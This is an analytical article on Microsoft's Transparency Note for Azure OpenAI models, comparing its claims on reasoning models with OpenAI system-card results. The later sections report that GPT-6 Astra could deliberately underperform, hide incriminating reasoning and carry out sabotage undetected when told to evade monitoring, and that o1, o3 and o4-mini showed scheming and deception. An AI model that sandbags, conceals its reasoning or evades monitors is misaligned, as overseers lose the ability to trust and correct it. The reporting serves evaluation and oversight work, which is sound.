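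Many other edits were trivial, such as changing "does not" to "doesn't", and some were incomplete. In 2025 Microsoft encouraged customers to use GPT-4, GPT-3, Codex and computer-use models "as approved in their Limited Access registration form". By 2026 it had added the o-series to that list, but not GPT-5, and had kept the reference to the form, which most customers no longer complete.

In a year, the only edit to the passage on GPT-3's training data was an added comma. Microsoft says that 60% of the weighted dataset came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The rest came from two sets of books, English-language Wikipedia, and an expanded version of WebText, another web collection.

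One sentence describes GPT-4's training data as public material and data that OpenAI had licensed. The text tab has no equivalent description for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. Customers can therefore learn most about the training of the oldest model in the table, though few are likely to choose it for a new product.

Another unchanged passage appears to be wrong. Both copies say that fine-tuning is available only for text and code models, not for vision or speech models. But in November 2024, five months before the first copy and about seventeen months before the second, Microsoft announced that fine-tuning GPT-4o with images was generally available.

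### Does the note cover GPT-6?

Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that all Foundry customers could use GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, by mid-September 2026. The April 2026 text predates the model and has no entry for it. Whether Microsoft has since added one is unconfirmed.

It is also unclear whether the note has a new address. Microsoft has placed related documents in its Foundry documentation, including its Limited Access page and its Transparency Note for image analysis, so a move is plausible but unconfirmed. Microsoft still listed the note in September.

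An update to the note matters more for GPT-6 than it did for GPT-5.5. The table has a row for the "GPT-5 series", so Microsoft could release another GPT-5 model without editing the table, but GPT-6 does not fit any row. Without an update, GPT-6 customers would have the general advice on prompts, human review and high-stakes uses, but would not know from the note which warnings for earlier models still apply.

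### One page, rewritten in place

Neither copy of the note has a date or a list of changes. Microsoft tells readers of translations that the US English version is definitive, but does not say when it last revised that version.

The release log is supposed to include major documentation updates, but between March 2023 and May 2026 it has no entry for a revision of the Transparency Note. It lists changes as small as new voices for an audio model, but not the addition of the warning about malicious instructions on screen, which could affect whether a company uses the product.

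Suppose a company assessed the computer-use model in April 2025, read the whole note, and approved a tool for its staff. A year later, the page would have a serious new warning, but the company would have no reason to look again and might never see it. If the tool then leaked a password, the company might also struggle to prove what Microsoft had told it when it approved the tool, because a link to the note in its records would lead to the current text.

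The lack of dates also makes old statements hard to judge. A reader who finds the passage on fine-tuning cannot tell whether Microsoft wrote it before or after announcing image support in the release log. Entries in the log are dated, so readers can see which one is newer and should take priority.

Keeping a single page lets Microsoft link to it from its responsible AI overview without updating the link for every model, and customers still using an old model will see any new warnings that apply to it. Separate notes for more than 20 models would repeat the same advice on bias and false answers, and would probably become inconsistent. Someone searching the web could also find an old note and mistake it for the current one.

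But Microsoft could keep these advantages and still add a dated list of significant changes at the bottom of the note, as it already does on the data and privacy page for the same service. Until then, a customer who needs to know what changed has to save a copy of the note and compare it with the next version.

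## What does the note say about reasoning models, and how much comes from OpenAI's system cards?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the April 2026 copy of the Transparency Note, Microsoft recommends them for work such as designing algorithms, developing strategy and finding subtle differences between contracts. It also makes several claims about their behaviour:

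- They can reason through safety rules and apply them more effectively. As a result, they do better on tests of illicit advice, stereotyped answers and known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.
- They may be worse than earlier models at personal or creative writing.
- They take longer to answer, so customers should allow for the delay.
- Their reasoning may increase some risks. Microsoft's example is o1, which showed improvements in persuasiveness and "simple in-context scheming".
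- On sensitive subjects, they are more likely to tone down an answer than to refuse. Microsoft says the same of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

Microsoft gives no test results for these claims and refers readers to OpenAI's system cards for details. The first claim closely follows OpenAI's wording.

### Safety rules, jailbreaks and stereotypes

The *o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the same three examples in the same order but makes a narrower claim. It says o3-mini matches the best available results on "certain benchmarks" for those risks, whereas Microsoft says reasoning models in general perform better.

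OpenAI attributes the results to deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches a model to work through OpenAI's written safety rules before it answers. Microsoft doesn't say whose rules it means, so a customer might expect the model to enforce the customer's own rules just as well.

OpenAI tested that separately, with mixed results. In one test, the developer told the model to act as a mathematics tutor and not give away the answer, and the user tried to trick it into doing so. o3-mini scored 0.94 out of 1, against 0.67 for GPT-4o. But in a broader test of conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's, both models scored only 0.75. The note leaves this out, though it would matter to anyone whose application depends on standing instructions.

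The main safety results from the same card are below. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, standard set | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmful requests, harder set | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Jailbreaks found in ChatGPT traffic | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Public jailbreaks added to standard requests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jailbreaks written by human testers | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
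| StrongReject jailbreak test | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Stereotyping test, ambiguous questions | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Stereotyping test, unambiguous questions | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

For the harmful requests, an automated grader checked whether each answer broke OpenAI's policies. OpenAI also tested for needless refusals with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). On these questions, o3-mini did no better than GPT-4o.

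Nearly all the improvement on jailbreaks is on StrongReject, an academic test that OpenAI scored using only the most effective tenth of the attack techniques for each request. GPT-4o had little room to improve on the other three tests. In a public jailbreaking contest, the average attacker succeeded 3.6% of the time against a near-final version of o3-mini, 4.0% against GPT-4o and 1.9% against o1. These results support Microsoft's claim about jailbreaks, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the model and the attack.

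The claim about stereotypes is weaker. The test in the table, BBQ, includes questions that can't be answered from the text provided. For example, a passage might mention an old man and a young man and then ask which is forgetful. The right response is that nobody can tell. o3-mini gave that response less often than GPT-4o, although the full o1 model scored 0.96, nearly matching GPT-4o. When the models did pick someone, o3-mini chose the stereotyped answer 88% of the time and GPT-4o did so 94% of the time.

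The reasoning models did much better when the text contained the answer. But a customer who chooses a small reasoning model to save money could get more unfounded guesses about people, and nothing in Microsoft's summary suggests this. OpenAI also asked models whether patients of various ages, races and genders should have priority for a kidney transplant. o3-mini showed the least bias of four models when the discrimination was explicit, and was in the middle when it was implicit.

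These results are for old models. OpenAI now marks its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini as describing a system no longer in production. In that card, the two models performed about as well as o1 on tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks, so the gains over GPT-4o did not keep growing with each release.

The same card reports that o3 gave false answers to questions about people 33% of the time, compared with 16% for o1. OpenAI explains that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong. Microsoft links to this card in the 2026 text and warns about false answers in general, but it does not mention that a newer reasoning model can make up more than an older one, a warning I would expect most customers to need.

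### Persuasion, scheming and risk levels

To measure persuasion, OpenAI took posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters gave 3,000 scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, to replies written by people and models. A reply from GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini had roughly an 80–90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human reply. In a separate comparison of short political messages, people preferred o1's to GPT-4o's 53.3% of the time, but they preferred GPT-4o's to o3-mini's.

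Microsoft is right that o1 was persuasive, but GPT-4o was almost as persuasive without a chain of thought, so a customer worried about manipulation would gain little by avoiding reasoning models.

Scheming means that an AI system pursues a goal while hiding this from its developers or users. OpenAI reports that o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 in an outside evaluator's tests for scheming, but still sometimes deceived people. Microsoft doesn't define the term or mention the later result for o3 and o4-mini. It says the new risks require "refined methods" of evaluation and monitoring, but doesn't name any.

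Microsoft also leaves out OpenAI's risk ratings. OpenAI's scorecard for o3-mini lists medium risk for persuasion, for autonomy, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low risk for cybersecurity. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI allowed a release. OpenAI based the biological rating on its finding that o3-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, though it could not enable non-experts to create one. OpenAI also rated o1 medium risk overall.

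Three months later, OpenAI had a new version of its risk framework with three tracked categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion, which Microsoft includes in its main example of a risk from reasoning, was no longer a tracked category.

### Toned-down answers

The claim that reasoning models soften their answers is harder to trace. OpenAI found that when testers tried to provoke unsafe answers, GPT-4o refused 34.2% of their requests, o3-mini 56% and o1 63.5%. Microsoft compares all three models with older ones, so these figures do not disprove its claim, but they suggest that GPT-4o and o1 handled sensitive requests quite differently, even though Microsoft groups them together.

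The description fits GPT-5 better. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI describes a training method called safe-completions, which judges whether the answer is safe instead of sorting users' requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The aim is to help as much as the safety rules allow. OpenAI contrasts GPT-5 with o3, which it had trained to refuse. But Microsoft made this claim in April 2025, four months before GPT-5 reached Azure, so it may have relied on its own observations.

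Whatever its origin, the advice is useful. A flat refusal gives an output filter almost nothing to check. A partial answer to a question about self-harm might discuss the subject at length. A strict filter could block that answer even if it is safe and helpful, while a loose one might let through any part that is unsafe. Microsoft says customers may need to adjust the filters' severity settings but doesn't say in which direction, and the right choice probably differs between a counselling charity and a shop.

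### What changed in a year

Between April 2025 and April 2026, Microsoft kept most of the note's wording on reasoning models but replaced "o-series" models with "reasoning models", a group that includes GPT-5. It kept o1 as the example for both the benefits and the risks.

Some of the claims may not hold for GPT-5. The warning about creative writing originally applied to the o-series, and Microsoft offers no new evidence that it applies to GPT-5. Microsoft also still recommends reasoning models for workflows "that require shorter context", although it advertised a limit of 272,000 tokens when it launched GPT-5 on Azure. That is long by most standards, though well below GPT-4.1's limit of one million.

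Microsoft made a larger change to its rule about the raw chain of thought, meaning the model's unedited reasoning:

| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o-series reasoning models | "Azure Direct Models" |
| What the safeguards protect | Raw chain of thought | Security more broadly, including raw chain of thought and biosecurity content |
| What breaks the rule | Trying to extract the raw chain of thought | Creating a security exploit, or evading or trying to evade a protection |
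| Possible penalty | Limited access to the service | Suspension |

In the new heading, Microsoft tells customers to "avoid triggering mandatory safeguards", but the rule beneath it forbids exploits and evasion. A vaccine company could trigger a biosecurity safeguard with an honest question, without attempting either. If an employee then rephrased the question, that might look like evasion. Microsoft does not explain how it would distinguish honest rephrasing from evasion.

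The rule also makes it harder for customers who cannot see the raw reasoning to follow Microsoft's advice to monitor these models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that software with access to a model's chain of thought was much better at detecting safety-relevant behaviour than software with access only to the model's actions and final answers.

The other major addition is a warning about emotional reliance. Microsoft says that GPT-5 reasoning models may sometimes suggest that they have emotions or a physical presence, express affection, impersonate others, or encourage people to keep talking. Users could form social relationships with the AI as a result. Microsoft asks developers to add safeguards, tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and inform them of the psychological risks.

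This passage is more practical than the one on scheming because it gives customers something to do, but it treats all GPT-5 models alike. OpenAI tested emotional reliance in long conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out bad responses. The share of responses that complied with its policy rose from 85.7% for GPT-5.1 to 95.3% for GPT-5.2 and 98.5% for GPT-5.4. These results give a customer running a companion-like service on GPT-5.1 a good reason to upgrade, but the customer would have to read OpenAI's card to find them.

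### Links that fall behind

The 2025 copy lists o3 and o4-mini as available, but the only system cards it links to for reasoning models are those for o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI released the o3 and o4-mini card that month, so the delay in linking to it may have been short. By April 2026 Microsoft had added a link to it, along with links to the cards for deep research and GPT-5.

By then the GPT-5 card was out of date. Microsoft names GPT-5.4 in the 2026 text but does not link to its card, which OpenAI had published on 5 March. A customer who followed every link in the note would therefore miss OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.4 is its first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI was not certain that the model could automate serious attacks, but could not rule it out.

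The gap is wider for GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than the April 2026 text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack a range of well-defended systems, without human direction at each stage.

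Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI did not find that Astra behaves worse in general, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

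None of this fits the note's account of reasoning models, in which the main cybersecurity danger is that somebody tricks the model. A link to the Astra card would help, but only for a while, because OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists newer documents, including cards or updates for GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.1 Terra. Microsoft could link to that page instead of adding each card by hand.

### The caution about GPT-5.4

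Microsoft also adds its own material, mostly about its filters and customers' duties. In its most specific addition about a recent model, Microsoft warns that GPT-5.4 has a higher risk than earlier versions of producing explicit content, and of producing harmful content when summarising. It recommends that customers evaluate their filter settings before launch and monitor the application afterwards.

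OpenAI's card supports the first part only weakly. GPT-5.4 scored 0.933 on deliberately difficult prompts about sexual content, compared with 0.961 for GPT-5.2. The failure rate therefore rose from 3.9% to 6.7%, roughly the same as GPT-5.1's. OpenAI nevertheless describes GPT-5.4 as generally on par with GPT-5.2 across its tests of harmful content.

On prompts typical of real use, however, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.4 would break its rules on sexual content less often than GPT-5.2, in about 4.7 of every 10,000 final answers compared with about 6. OpenAI made the estimate by having GPT-5.4 write new final answers for conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic. The caution could still be correct for Azure, where customers may use the model for different tasks, but it makes the model look much worse than OpenAI's figures do.

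The card has no section on summarising, so the second part of the caution probably has another source. Microsoft may have found the problem in its own tests, or heard about it from customers or OpenAI, but it does not say. Summarising is one of the note's recommended uses, and a company that condenses thousands of call transcripts a day needs to know whether to expect one harmful summary in a hundred or one in a million.

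### The same model with different safeguards

There are good reasons to rely on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI can examine versions of a model that customers never receive, including ones without the final safety training, and has brought in outside specialists to look for dangers. Many of its results should also apply to Azure. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks on Astra without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the scores measure the model itself, which Microsoft says is the same on Azure.

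The case is much weaker for protections outside the model. For Astra, OpenAI added a system that watches for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools in OpenAI's external deployment. Microsoft hosts its models separately and does not let OpenAI see customers' prompts, so customers cannot assume this system covers them. In its launch post for Astra, Microsoft lists content filtering, safety evaluations, monitoring and access controls, but does not mention an equivalent system.

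Computer use is a smaller example. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 on asking for confirmation before financial transactions. But OpenAI uses a system message to give the model its policy on when to ask. If Azure does not supply the same message, the model might behave differently. Customers should test the model's behavior before they let it spend money.

An application on Azure could also be safer than the model was in OpenAI's tests, since Microsoft's filters may block the model's harmful answers. Finding out requires testing the model and filters together, with the settings the customer will use.

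Microsoft has done some testing before release, but has published little about it. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, Microsoft published a post quoting Sarah Bird, by then its chief product officer for responsible AI, as saying that the company's AI Red Team had found it to have "one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model". She said it performed as well as o3 or better. In the post, Microsoft gives no scores, does not list the tests or describe the attacks, and does not say whether the team tested GPT-5 with Azure's filters on.

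Microsoft said even less about its own tests of Astra, which OpenAI assessed as a more dangerous model. It cited OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model and referred to evaluations that OpenAI planned to publish. Microsoft reported no red-team findings of its own, and reminded customers that they remain responsible for choosing and configuring suitable controls.
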